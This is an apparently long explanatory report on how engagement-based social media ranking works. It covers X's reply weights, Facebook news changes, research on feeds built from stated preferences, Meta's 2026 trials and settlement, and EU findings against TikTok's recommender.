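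Cutting the reply weight might make reliable news less prominent. Li and Gao used an existing collection of tweets about the 2024 election. Among tweets with the same total engagement, replies made up 46.4% of the engagement with tweets linking to reliable websites and 33.0% for unreliable ones. If all the other reactions were likes, 100 reactions would score 653 points for the reliable source and 479 for the unreliable one under the 2023 weights. With X's August 2026 reply weight of 5, they would score 259 and 199. The unreliable source's score would then be 23% lower than the reliable one's, instead of 27% lower. The reply weight can thus reward political quarrels and also help reliable news, so lowering it may reduce both effects.

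Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, responded to the Stanford findings by saying that angry replies had been the largest cause of ragebait. He said X had recently given the reply prediction "a 15x boost" for friends' posts, according to Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats*. In the August code, the bonus multiplies the reply weight by four, not fifteen. Bier claimed that ragebait had fallen sharply but gave no data, and the Engadget reporter hadn't noticed a drop.

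All the measurements of X's politics described here predate 2026, when X published a ranker built on the design of its Grok model. We therefore can't tell from them whether the conservative tilt has continued since the change.

In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) examined the code that X released in 2025, which reflects an earlier stage of its move to Grok. They started from the finished feed and traced each decision back through about 615,000 lines of code until they found its source or reached something X had withheld. They found 13 such gaps, including missing models, label lists and settings. The parts that filter and rank posts were among the hardest to inspect. For example, the code shows where the system attaches Grok's labels to a post but not how Grok chooses them, so outsiders can't check whether Grok treats left-wing and right-wing posts alike.

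Repeating the 2023 experiment on the new ranker would be a more direct way than a code audit to find out how it affects the politics people see, because an audit doesn't measure exposure. The European Commission is looking into the risks of the switch to a Grok-based recommender, according to the Law Society Gazette's *X faces probe over Grok roll-out in EU* (2026).

### News on Facebook around two ranking changes

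Fraxanet and colleagues studied 6.3 million links to 1,231 popular news sites that Americans saw on Facebook between January 2017 and December 2020. Facebook supplied monthly counts of views, clicks and reactions, broken down by users' estimated politics, with random noise added to protect privacy.

Each site had a score for political leaning, based on which voters shared its links on Twitter, and another for quality, based on expert ratings. The researchers averaged the leaning of the sites that conservatives clicked on, did the same for liberals, and used the difference to measure ideological segregation. For example, on a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), averages of 0.65 for conservatives and 0.40 for liberals would give a gap of 0.25.

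Engagement with news fell during 2017, rose from early 2018 until early 2020, and then dropped abruptly. The start of the rise coincides with the launch of MSI. The drop roughly coincides with a less well-documented change, probably in March 2020, that reduced the weight of reshares.

The ideological gap shrank for most of the four years, but it widened around both turning points, moderately in 2018 and sharply in 2020. Conservatives caused most of the 2020 increase by clicking more on far-right sites, while liberals' choices hardly changed. The share of clicks going to low-quality sites ranged from about 20% to 30%. It dipped around both turning points and then rebounded, reaching about 30% in 2020.

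Segregation therefore increased once when engagement was starting to rise and once when it was falling, so total engagement is a poor guide to how a ranking change affects the news people see. Fraxanet and colleagues suggest looking at who performs each action. People with strong political views commented and clicked "angry" much more per view than people in the centre, but the two groups differed less in how often they shared. If Facebook cut the weight of shares and kept the weight of comments high, it would have given relatively more influence to the people with the strongest views. The same reasoning would explain the increase in segregation in 2018, when Facebook raised the weight of comments.

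The idea is consistent with the data, but the data make it hard to test. The Covid-19 pandemic reached the United States in the same month as the likely second change and could explain the fall in engagement, the interest in unreliable sites and the move to the right. Views of links to other kinds of site changed direction at about the same times, so the causes weren't specific to news. The counts also can't distinguish a small group of very active users from a change in the average reader. The gap measures clicks, which depend on people's choices as well as on what Facebook showed them.

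### Four years of less news

Facebook made a more direct change in February 2021, when it announced tests to show people less political and news content. It extended the tests to more users that August and applied the policy worldwide in 2022. Meta tightened the policy further in 2023 and ended it in January 2025.

Talaga and colleagues followed 40 American news organisations from January 2016 to February 2025, using 5.2 million Facebook posts and 7.9 billion reactions. Facebook doesn't publish how many people see each post, so they used reactions as a proxy for visibility. They used a statistical method to find when the pattern of reactions changed, without using the dates of Facebook's announcements, and then compared the changes with those dates.

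The average news post received 2,397 reactions in the year to March 2021 and about 520 between June 2023 and April 2024, a fall of 78%. The first figure was unusually high because it covered the 2020 election and most of the pandemic's first year. Compared with the average of 1,551 in the period before that year, the fall is still 66%.

News organisations didn't post less, and a general decline in Facebook use is unlikely to explain the fall in reactions to news. In a difference-in-differences comparison, reactions to 21 non-news pages, including those of Walmart, Netflix and the National Football League, rose by 78% while reactions to news fell. Reactions to the two groups had moved roughly in parallel before 2021. The number of American users was also stable, and the share of Americans who got news from Facebook rose from 28% to 32%.

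Talaga and colleagues argue against another possible explanation, that people lost interest in news. They report that traffic to the websites of some of the same outlets stayed fairly steady and that news sharing didn't fall in the same way on other platforms. Reactions to news posts then nearly doubled, from 633 to 1,193, around the time Meta dropped the policy, and a loss of interest would be unlikely to reverse so suddenly.

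The timing fits less well than this suggests. The estimated date of the recovery is early December 2024, a month before Meta's announcement, although the margin of error includes the announcement date. The recovery also fell between a presidential election and an inauguration, when interest in politics would have been high anyway. The 2023 drop happened around the time of Meta's ban on news in Canada, which would have removed Canadian readers' reactions without any change in ranking. And if Facebook was promoting entertainment more at the time, brands and sports leagues would have gained and news would have lost out even without a policy aimed at news. Reduced visibility remains the best explanation for most of the fall, but the study can't show exactly how much each change contributed.

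Facebook shrank the audience for news mainly by deciding to show less political content. Giving less weight to predicted comments and shares for political posts was only part of that decision. The policy also reduced low-quality outlets' advantage in reactions. Over the nine years studied, low-quality outlets averaged 2,924 reactions per post and high-quality outlets 915, but while the policy was in force, their reaction levels became very similar. When it ended, reactions increased for low- and medium-quality outlets but not for high-quality ones. Talaga and colleagues can't yet tell whether that increase reflects the new ranking or the turbulent start of Trump's second term.

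## Would a feed built on what people say they want look different, and would they keep using it?

Most feeds infer what people want mainly from what they do. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) argue that this can mislead even a company whose only aim is to make its users happy. They compare such a company to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips and refills it. The guest may have loved the chips, or may have hoped someone would take the bowl away. If the bowl had held salad, the guest would probably have welcomed a refill.

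### Why a longer visit can be worth less

The theory divides a user into an impulsive side and a reflective side. Each post has a chance *p* of catching the impulsive side, in which case the user goes on to the next post without considering whether to leave. Kleinberg and colleagues call *p* the "moreishness" of the content. If a post doesn't catch the impulsive side, the reflective side decides whether to stay. The reflective side gets an average value *v* from each post while it is interested, and after each one there is a chance *q* that it wants another. For every post, the user also gives up *W*, the value of whatever else they could have been doing.

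On each visit, the user therefore first sees an average of 1/(1 − *q*) posts that their reflective side enjoys, and gains *v* − *W* from each. Impulse then keeps them there for another *p*/(1 − *p*) posts. They get nothing from these posts and lose *W* on each.

posts viewed = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

value of the visit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *W* × *p*/(1 − *p*)

With *v* = 1.5 and *W* = 1, the user gains half a point from each post while the interest lasts. The table starts from a feed with no moreishness and changes one thing at a time.

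| Feed | *p* | *q* | Posts viewed | Value of the visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 0.8 | 5 | 2.5 |
| More moreish | 1/2 | 0.8 | 6 | 1.5 |
| More moreish still | 2/3 | 0.8 | 7 | 0.5 |
| Too moreish | 3/4 | 0.8 | 0 (would be 8) | 0 (would be −0.5) |
| Interesting for longer | 0 | 5/6 | 6 | 3.0 |

Two of these changes lengthen the average visit from five posts to six. One raises the visit's value by half a point and the other lowers it by one point, but both would pass an A/B test that measured only visit length.

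Users also decide reflectively whether to open the app, and they can foresee getting stuck there. With these numbers, they stay away once *p* passes about 0.71. Just below that point, visits reach their maximum length of seven and a half posts and are worth nothing to the user. Engagement in the model can therefore rise steadily and then collapse, which would explain why some of the heaviest users suddenly delete their accounts.

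Kleinberg and colleagues point out that even a well-meaning outsider who built a browser extension to rerank posts based on a user's activity would make the same mistake, so the problem doesn't require a greedy company.

### Reading value from whether people come back

In this model, both sides influence clicks and viewing time, but only the reflective side determines whether someone visits. A company could therefore learn more about value from whether people return than from what they click. Agarwal and colleagues pursue this idea in *System-2 Recommenders*, a 2024 paper cited in *Recommendation and Temptation* (2024). They use a temporal point process, a statistical model of when events happen, to try to separate utility from engagement.

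*Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022) models people as visiting more often when what they see is worth more to them than a natural rate of decay, and as visiting less and eventually leaving when it regularly falls short. Under this rule alone, satisfied users' visits would increase without limit, so the model adds a level of interest that long use reduces.

Return visits are a coarse measure, though. The user in the table comes back to a feed worth 0.5 as reliably as to one worth 3, because both are better than the alternative. The signal is also slow and noisy, which is why companies look for surrogate measures.

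A more serious difficulty is that people may open the app on impulse too. Kleinberg and colleagues leave out addiction in the strict sense, in which past use changes what a person gets from later use. *Bonsai* (El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues, 2026) describes OneSec, a tool that makes people wait before a chosen app opens, to interrupt habitual use. If someone needs that tool, their return visits are weak evidence that they value the app.

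### Behaviour is evidence too

What people say they want is also an imperfect measure of what they do want. Someone who asks for science but reads celebrity gossip every evening may be failing to resist temptation, or may like gossip and prefer not to admit it. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the wishes of a person's reflective side are the real ones, so their model can't distinguish between these two explanations.

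In the interview *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement* (Hendrix, 2024), Jonathan Stray, who studies recommender systems at the University of California, Berkeley, argued that behaviour can show what people value. He said that people who return to a product over months or years are probably getting something out of it, and that we do spend more time on things that matter to us.

People also hold back when they have to write down what they want. In the study by El Malki and colleagues, one participant wanted to see less about a political conflict that was affecting their mental health, but felt it was wrong to write this down when other people had to live through the conflict. Another thought that ordinary feeds create echo chambers anyway, yet said "it just feels bad to explicitly write these rules". A system that tracked what these two skipped might have detected preferences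 they were reluctant to state.

People have less room to idealise their answers when asked about particular posts than when asked about feeds in general. Readers in the Twitter audit, who were asked about particular tweets, slightly preferred those ranked by engagement overall, though not the political ones.

### News chosen for somebody else

In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) gave young Americans one minute to scroll through eight Facebook posts and react as they normally would. Participants then divided ten coins among eight similar posts, according to how much of each kind they wanted in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to high-quality sources, but did not react to those sources significantly more often.

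Twenty of them, aged 19 to 24, then built a feed from 15 other posts. Kim and colleagues compared each feed with a ranking of the same posts by their original engagement on Facebook, using a measure that gives the most weight to the top positions. The participants' feeds matched the engagement ranking less well than randomly drawn feeds did, so participants must have tended to rank low or discard the posts with the most engagement. Participants moved trustworthy sources up, and their feeds had about as even a mix of left and right as the engagement ranking.

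But each participant built the feed for one of three invented young people (a liberal activist, an undecided "free thinker" or a conservative) rather than for themselves. Kim and colleagues did this to reduce the pressure to give respectable answers, though it may have added a different pressure. A person might put fact-checks in a stranger's feed out of duty but never read them themselves. The results are therefore better evidence of what young adults think a feed ought to contain than of what they would enjoy.

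The study design also favours finding a gap. The researchers left out four people who showed none, and they counted a gap whenever someone reacted to low-quality news after giving that kind of post one coin or less. An even split would have given each post 1.25 coins, so giving one coin hardly means rejecting the post. The engagement ranking was also the same for everyone, whereas a real feed would have adapted to each reader.

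Four of the 20 participants built feeds much like the engagement ranking. Two deliberately reasoned like a company that wants to keep people on its site. The other two wanted educational, trustworthy posts but didn't know which outlets were reliable, so they ended up choosing whatever caught their attention. A feed that followed the second pair's stated wishes would have needed someone else's quality ratings.

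### Ranking by caring, tradition or pleasure

In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026) had people rerank posts from their own X feeds by 19 basic values, such as caring, achievement and tradition, from a list by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. The language model GPT-4o scored every post from 0 to 6 on each value, and users set a slider for each value between −1 and 1. If someone sets caring to 1, wealth to −0.5 and the rest to 0, a post that scores 4 for caring and 2 for wealth gets 4 − 1 = 3 points. X uses the same kind of weighted sum, but with predicted reactions instead of values.

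Forty-seven people could move all 19 sliders, and the researchers compared 188 of their feeds with X's order. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones and 0 for unrelated ones. The average was 0.06, so, ignoring ties, the two rankings ranked the same post higher in about 53% of pairs.

The low correlation shows that the reranked feeds differ from X's, but not that they are better, since sorting the posts alphabetically would also give a correlation near zero. As in other reranking studies, X had already selected the posts, which could weaken any correlation with its order.

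The slider settings do seem to partly reflect users' values, with an average correlation of 0.39 between each person's settings and their answers to a 57-question survey of personal values. Pleasure and novelty were the most prominent values in X's order, while the users' settings mostly raised posts about other people's welfare, along with some about independence and change.

The differences were measurable, but people did not always notice them. In an experiment with 250 people, including the 47, participants tried to pick which of two unlabelled feeds followed their own settings. Those who had changed a single slider were right 72.6% of the time, and those who had changed more than one, 61.5%. Since guessing gives 50%, 61.5% is what we would expect if people recognised their own feed in 23% of trials and guessed in the rest. In an earlier experiment with 141 people, which ranked posts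 by one of each person's most important values, participants were right 76.1% of the time.

All participants were in the United States and used the sliders in one sitting. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues did not test whether anyone would choose such a feed over X's or still use it a month later.

### Quality ratings and a two-year wait

The best evidence on whether people keep using a different feed comes from companies that rank content by other measures as well as engagement. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024), by Stray, Ravi Iyer, Cunningham and others, makes about 20 propositions and lists the public evidence for each. It grew out of an off-the-record workshop with staff from several large platforms. Iyer, who worked at Meta for four and a half years, and Stray later discussed the evidence with Hendrix.

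One group of signals rates the quality of a post regardless of who sees it, such as YouTube's quality judgements and LinkedIn's predictions of whether a post shares "knowledge and advice". A second group comes from surveys about single posts, such as whether a user wants more like this one. As with YouTube's star ratings, a model predicts the answers of people who weren't asked. Stray remarked that this sounds ridiculous but uses the same technology as predicting a click.

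In 2019 Facebook ran a test called the "Minimum Integrity Holdout", in which it ranked some users' feeds without its predictions of clickbait, authoritativeness and other aspects of quality. Stray said that these users used Facebook less. According to Iyer, protections of this sort reduce engagement at first, and their benefit takes two years to appear.

A two-week test would show only the loss. Iyer added that it is hard to persuade colleagues to accept worse figures now for better ones in two years, since nobody really knows what will be good by then.

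The interview gives no figures for the holdout, and Stray said the paper aimed partly to document cases where ranking for quality helps, so it may cover cases where it doesn't less thoroughly. Because the test removed all the quality predictions at once, it can't show which of them kept people coming back. Still, it suggests that ranking by both quality and engagement can retain users better than ranking by engagement alone. Stray doubts that any large platform has ranked by engagement alone since about 2015, though Iyer said that engagement still dominates the formulas.

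Dropping engagement altogether more clearly reduces use. El Malki and colleagues cite Twitter figures from late 2021, when people kept on a chronological feed saw about 38% fewer posts a day, and Meta's 2020 experiments, in which largely chronological feeds cut time spent by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. These figures don't show whether those people were worse off. In the worked example, reducing *p* from 2/3 to 1/2 shortens visits by 14% and triples their value, but the company would see only that visits got shorter.

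### Asking people whether they will return

Meta has tried to combine surveys with retention. *Retentive Relevance* (2026), by Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, all Meta staff, describes a survey question shown after videos on one large platform. It asked people how "likely or unlikely" they were to return to see more posts like the one they had just been shown. The team collected 63,708 answers in 18 countries around the end of 2024. The question could follow any video, including one the person had skipped, and the team reweighted the answers to account for the kinds of people who ignore surveys.

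The answers predicted whether someone would return the next day better than engagement did, and better than answers to two other questions, about whether the video matched the person's interests and whether it was worth their time. The advantage was largest for people with little history on the platform. The team then used predicted answers to adjust scores in the last stage of ranking, and reported gains in retention, engagement and content quality in a 14-day A/B test.

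Meta's researchers favoured a survey question that asks people to forecast their behaviour, because it predicted returns better than "Was this video worth your time?" A feed built on those forecasts is not built on stated preferences, since someone who keeps coming back against their better judgement could truthfully answer "very likely". The question about whether a video was worth their time comes closer to asking what people think of it on reflection.

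The correlation between answers about returning and answers about time well spent also varied by subject. It was 0.69 for videos about motivation, learning and do-it-yourself projects, and 0.51 for videos about celebrities, technology and fashion. A ranking trained on intent to return could therefore favour celebrity videos that people expect to come back for but don't consider worth their time. The company measured success by whether people returned the next day, so its results can't show whether this happens or whether the gain would last for months.

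### Feeds that people describe in words

Bonsai, the system built by El Malki and colleagues, replaces engagement ranking with ranking based on a user's written description of the feed they want. It works on Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build feeds. A language model turns the description into a list of sources and a set of rules about what to include or leave out, then scores posts against those rules. Users can edit every step and decide how much relevance, recency and popularity count in the final order.

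Fifteen Bluesky users, nearly all academics, tried it for at least a week and built 36 feeds. Many of their requests would be hard to express through clicks. One person wanted colleagues' posts about research but not about politics, and another wanted to avoid "outrage-farming content". Some were relieved that a like no longer changed what they would see next, so they could like a post just to be friendly.

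The system did roughly what people asked. Independent raters checked a sample of posts against the written requests and judged that 70% were relevant and 7% should have been excluded.

Keeping the feed going was harder. Four participants worked at improving theirs and thought the effort worthwhile. Five were satisfied with the first version and left it mostly alone. The other six were disappointed with their first feed and either stopped using it or built a new one. One participant, pleased with a feed that kept politics out of science news, wanted more control but said, "I also want to continue to be lazy". The study had few participants and no comparison group, so it can't show what share of ordinary users would stay, but it suggests that the effort would drive many away.

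Stray had earlier told Hendrix that most feed controls are used by only 1% or 2% of users. The small "X" that removes a post on Facebook and Instagram gets more use because it appears on every post.

*Compass* (Barua, Wang and Zhang, 2026) tries to reduce the effort by asking users about their preferences as they watch. Its browser extension for Shorts, YouTube's short-video feed, detects when someone might want a change. If a person watches several video-game clips and then dislikes one, it may offer to avoid such clips in future. When the feed has too few videos of a kind the person asked for, the extension searches for some, then plays and likes them in a background tab so that YouTube will recommend more. It can also insert or remove videos directly.

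The researchers compared two small groups over ten days. Eight people used Compass, and seven used a version without the prompts, where they had to open a settings page themselves if they wanted to restart the process.

| Measure | Compass | Without prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Share of videos that matched what people had asked to see | 49.3% | 20.3% |
| Share of watch time spent on those videos | 58.7% | 21.0% |
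| Changes to existing requests, per person | 11.5 | 0.14 |

Only one person in the second group revised a request, and another forgot the tool existed. Compass searches for matching videos, which partly explains their higher share, so the watch-time figures are more informative. For people with Compass, matching videos made up a larger share of viewing time than of the videos themselves, so their behaviour partly matched what they had said they wanted. In the other group the two shares were almost the same, so people may have found the topics they had asked for no more absorbing than the rest.

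Participants with Compass felt significantly more in control of their feeds. They also rated their time as better spent, but with 15 people that difference was too small to distinguish from chance. The researchers recruited them through personal contacts, paid them $80 each and asked them to complete up to five half-hour sessions on a computer. Their continued use is therefore weak evidence of whether people would keep such a tool on their phones.

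### Do the new controls change the objective?

El Malki and colleagues report that Meta has announced Instagram and Threads features that give people finer control over the topics they see, and that Musk has promised X users will be able to adjust their feeds by asking the chatbot Grok. They warn that such features could become "user agency theatre", in which a company points to controls that few people use and keeps ranking posts as before.

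A feed control can work as promised without changing the ranking objective. Suppose someone tired of political arguments asks for more cooking. Under X's August 2026 weights, a like is worth 0.5 points and a reply is worth 5. A recipe with an 8% chance of a like and a 0.5% chance of a reply scores 0.065. A post insisting that carbonara must never contain cream, with a 3% chance of a like and a 4% chance of a reply, scores 0.215. If the control doubles the score of every cooking post, the two get 0.13 and 0.43. Both rise above the political posts, but the argumentative carbonara post still ranks above the recipe.

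A user's request changes the objective only if it affects how posts on the same topic are ranked against each other. The sliders that Jahanbakhsh and colleagues tested do this by replacing X's score entirely, though only among posts that X has already selected. Bonsai does it too, unless the user gives popularity a large weight. Compass leaves the objective unchanged. It feeds simulated views and likes to YouTube's system, which still ranks by engagement.

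A company could let users change the ranking objective with requests in plain language. A language model could score each post against a request that doesn't mention a topic, such as "posts I won't regret", and that score could be added to the ranking with its own weight. Outsiders could check for this by making such a request from test accounts and seeing whether the order of posts on the same subject changes.

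However, people may not think to ask for more variety, a slower pace or less compulsive viewing. Compass users could have requested any of these, but they mostly named subjects, such as Beatles history or New York restaurants. Barua and colleagues attribute this partly to prompts that appear while people scroll, which draw attention to whatever is on the screen. They propose suggesting a wider range of requests to users.

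## What have courts and regulators found about time and growth targets?

Meta has set goals for the time people, including teenagers, spend on Instagram, and US trials put some of those goals on record in 2026. The documents reported from the trials contain no ranking weights. Neither the main jury verdict nor the settlement that followed specifies what Meta's ranking score should reward. European regulators have gone further by telling TikTok to adapt its recommender system, but their findings are still preliminary.

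### Instagram's goals on the record

Much of the evidence came out in a Los Angeles trial. A 20-year-old Californian known as Kaley sued Meta and Google, claiming that Instagram and YouTube had addicted her as a child and damaged her mental health. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, testified on 18 February. According to Daily Journal's *Zuckerberg defends Instagram policies in first bellwether social media addiction trial* (2026), Kaley's lawyer, Mark Lanier, showed jurors internal "milestones" in which daily use of Instagram rose from 40 minutes per user in 2023 to 46 minutes by 2026.

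More documents emerged in August in Oakland, where four states took Meta to trial. The Next Web's *‘The young ones are the best ones’* describes a 2016 email that named "teen time spent" as Instagram's overall company goal. Luciano-Adams (2026) reports in *Meta Chief Zuckerberg Testifies in High-Stakes Social Media Addiction Trial* that two other documents, from the Los Angeles trial, mention teenagers.

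| Document | What it contains | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Email, 2016 | "Teen time spent" as Instagram's overall company goal | Target |
| Staff emails about 2017 | Teens as the company's "top priority" | A priority, with no mention of time |
| Performance review, 2022 | Mosseri's main goal of keeping Instagram culturally relevant, "as measured by time, and sharing, particularly with teens" | A measure of success, close to a target |
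| "Milestones" | 40 minutes a day in 2023, 46 by 2026 | Forecast or target |

A target is a result that managers ask staff to achieve, and a forecast is a result they expect. The 2016 email describes a target, as does a 2015 email about increasing time spent by 12%. The milestones, which rise 15% over three years (a little under 5% a year), are harder to classify. The word "milestone" suggests a target, but a company might also forecast more viewing to plan its servers or advertising sales. Knowing whether anyone at Instagram was held accountable for missing the milestones would help determine which they were.

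A ranking weight is different from a time target or a growth target. In the reported documents, the closest thing to a description of the ranking is a remark by someone at Meta that the algorithm was "absolutely tuned to maximize engagement in a maximally principle-less way". This is one insider's opinion, and it leaves out which actions the score rewarded and by how much.

A target can shape a feed even if it isn't in the ranking formula, as TikTok's goal of more daily users did. A company can also drop its time goals but keep a ranking score that rewards time. Instagram's feed ranking still uses a prediction of time spent.

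### Zuckerberg's reply

Zuckerberg told Congress in 2024 that he did not give Instagram's team "goals around increasing the amount of time" people spend. In court he said the company once had such goals, but that he later decided against them and told teams to focus on usefulness and value. He called time spent a "proxy" for whether people find the app valuable, and said he assumed that "if something is valuable, then people will do it more".

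Lanier asked whether people also do more of something when it is addictive. Zuckerberg replied, "I'm not sure what to say to that" (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026). He accepted that it could be true but didn't think it applied to Instagram.

Most of the documents about time spent are from 2017 or 2018, according to Luciano-Adams, so they don't contradict what Zuckerberg said in 2024 about current practice. Mosseri's 2022 review is harder to reconcile with that statement. Perhaps Instagram's teams had no official time goals while Mosseri, the head of Instagram, still judged his own success partly by time spent. Staff choosing between two versions of a feed would probably know which figure he was watching. Zuckerberg also testified that time spent is one of the few measures a company can use to compare itself with competitors.

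Zuckerberg's assumption that people use an app more when they find it more valuable is only partly right. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, a visit can get longer while becoming less valuable. Zuckerberg made a similar point when he said that it is bad for Meta in the long term if people use an app more than they want to. If he is right, Meta has a reason to care whether people want to spend the time they do, but it can't tell that from minutes per day.

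The growth documents mostly concern age. A 2018 presentation reported that people who joined Facebook at 11 had nearly four times the long-term retention of those who joined at 20, and concluded that to win teenagers the company had to "bring them in as tweens". Facebook's minimum age was 13. Zuckerberg said that people had misconstrued the document and that it might refer to separate services for younger children. People who joined at 11 may also have differed in other ways from those who joined at 20, so the retention figure doesn't show that starting young made them stay.

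### Verdicts in Los Angeles and New Mexico

On 25 March the Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent and awarded Kaley $6 million, half of it in punitive damages. Meta's share was 70%, or $4.2 million, according to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026). Both companies said they would appeal.

The jury had to decide whether Kaley's compulsive use of the apps was a "substantial factor" in her problems and whether defective design had directly caused her distress. It did not have to decide whether the apps had created her problems. Her lawyers blamed infinite scroll, constant notifications, autoplaying videos and beauty filters, among other things. The verdict covers the design as a whole, so it can't show how much blame, if any, the jurors put on how the feed ranked posts.

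The lawyers concentrated on design because Section 230, a 1996 federal law, protects companies from liability for what their users post. The top court in Massachusetts accepted a similar approach in April, ruling that Section 230 did not bar the state's design claims against Meta.

The New Mexico verdict came a day before the one in Los Angeles and had less to do with time targets. A jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading people about safety and failing to protect young users from sexual predators. The jury found 75,000 violations, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026), so the penalty works out at $5,000 per violation. In August a court there ordered Meta to pay another $567 million to address the harm and limited under-18s to 90 hours a month, about three hours a day.

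### What the $17 billion settlement changes

The Oakland trial opened on 18 August. Its jury was advisory, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers was to decide whether Meta was liable. Meta settled eight days later without admitting wrongdoing, so the court never ruled on whether the "teen time spent" goal had led Meta to break the law.

The agreement covers 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, and is worth up to $17.1 billion over ten years. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) reports that Texas settled separately for more than $1 billion. This probably explains why Meta gives a total of about $18 billion. About $5 billion depends on TikTok, YouTube and Snap accepting similar restrictions and on Meta's rivals making comparable payments.

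Gonzalez Rogers approved the settlement on 26 August, the day she received it. Daily Journal's *Meta reaches $17B settlement over youth mental health harms* reports that she worried about ways around the controls and about teenagers whose parents can't or won't supervise them. She decided not to prolong the case "for a tweak".

| Subject | What Meta must do for teenagers | Effect on the ranking score |
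|---|---|---|
| Daily limit | Block access after two hours across Instagram and Facebook, unless a parent relaxes the limit | None |
| Night | Block access from midnight to 6am by default | None |
| Notifications | Mute most of them at night and during school hours | None |
| Pauses | Interrupt use after 60 and 90 minutes in a day, with a notice after 15 minutes without a break | None |
| Likes | Hide the numbers of likes and reactions by default | None directly |
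| Sensitive subjects | Interrupt repeated exposure to posts on subjects such as fitness, idealised bodies and distress | Limits what the ranking can show, but sets no weights |
| Choice of feed | Offer a chronological feed of accounts the teenager follows | Replaces the score for those who choose it |

None of these terms restricts which reactions Meta may predict or how heavily it may weight them. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) describes the optional feed as one that doesn't use an algorithm to target teenagers "with content aimed to keep them endlessly scrolling". By that description, anyone who doesn't choose the optional feed keeps the kind the states had complained about.

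Meta has until late December 2026 to provide the chronological feed option. It must offer this feed within ten days of identifying a new teenage account and every 90 days after that. The prompts can't favour either answer, and teenagers can turn the reminders off. Most feed controls get little use, but these prompts could make this one an exception. In Bansal and Hendrix (2026), *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, Meetali Jain of the advocacy group Tech Justice Law argues that the settlement still relies too much on parents and leaves default algorithms alone. Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, points out that it doesn't address infinite scroll.

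The daily limit could change what Meta gains from its ranking without changing the score. Once the limit applies, a more absorbing feed can't add any time for a teenager who would otherwise spend three hours on the apps, but a teenager who spends 46 minutes a day is still more than an hour below the limit. Messaging and videos of at least 22 minutes don't count towards the limit, so a company that wanted more time from its heaviest teenage users would have a reason to recommend longer videos.

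An independent auditor will have access to Meta's staff, systems and raw data, but only to check that the company keeps to the agreement. Jeff Allen, the former Facebook data scientist, expects that the states will have to keep the audit reports confidential. PPC Land notes that the auditor must publish a summary of each report, without confidential material.

### What the EU asks of recommender systems

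The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates recommender systems directly. Platforms must explain in their terms and conditions which criteria matter most to their recommendations and why some matter more than others. Services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer a version of their recommendations that isn't based on profiling, the automated use of personal data to predict things such as someone's interests. These larger services must assess the risks of their systems every year and take effective steps to reduce them.

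The duty to explain doesn't require platforms to disclose numerical weights. A platform can say that a predicted reply counts for more than a predicted like without saying whether it counts for ten times as much or 27 times. X's published code gives more detail than the duty requires.

A feed without profiling can still rank by engagement. For example, a list of the most-liked videos in a country would qualify because it uses no information about the viewer. Germano and colleagues found, however, that popularity rankings can favour extreme items.

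The duty to assess and reduce risks can extend to the ranking itself. In preliminary findings in February 2026, the European Commission objected to TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and "highly personalised recommender system" (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). It said TikTok's screen-time tools were too easy to dismiss. It wanted TikTok to phase out infinite scroll, introduce effective breaks and adapt the recommender, but its summary didn't specify how the recommender should change.

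It also criticised TikTok for disregarding signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors used the app at night and how often people opened it. Many companies, including Kuaishou, count frequent opening as a success, but a regulator can read it as a warning. Deciding who is right takes other evidence, such as surveys or sleep data.

TikTok called the February findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" and promised to challenge them (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). The maximum fine is 6% of the worldwide turnover of TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, or about $11 billion if ByteDance reached the $186 billion in turnover it reportedly hoped for in 2025.

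On 6 November 2026 the European Commission added a preliminary finding that TikTok's feed creates "rabbit holes", in which someone interested in sadness, isolation or body image is recommended more of the same (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*). TikTok called this "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026). The Commission doesn't appear to have made a final decision on this finding or its earlier one against TikTok. In July it also preliminarily found addictive design in Instagram and Facebook.

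### How TikTok rated its own risk

Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, examines the risk report TikTok wrote for the DSA in 2025. In it, TikTok accepts that repeatedly viewing "Concentrated Content" may harm people even when every video complies with its rules. But TikTok rates this risk only as part of a broad category that also includes extended use and social comparison, which it puts at "Medium-High" before its safeguards and "Medium" after them.

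The main safeguard is a set of "dispersion" models that avoid recommending several similar videos in a row. TikTok doesn't say how much repetition the models allow, which matters because similar videos can be spaced out and still be common. If the models allowed one video about sadness in every three, someone who watched 200 videos could see about 67 on that subject.

Isola also finds that TikTok's evidence doesn't show whether this safeguard works. To support the lower rating, TikTok cites its removals of videos that break its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges, but dispersion applies to videos that TikTok leaves up. A better test would compare how many videos on one theme people saw in a row, and in total, with and without the models. It should also look separately at the most exposed users, because an average could hide a small group who see little else.

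### Feed laws for minors and free speech

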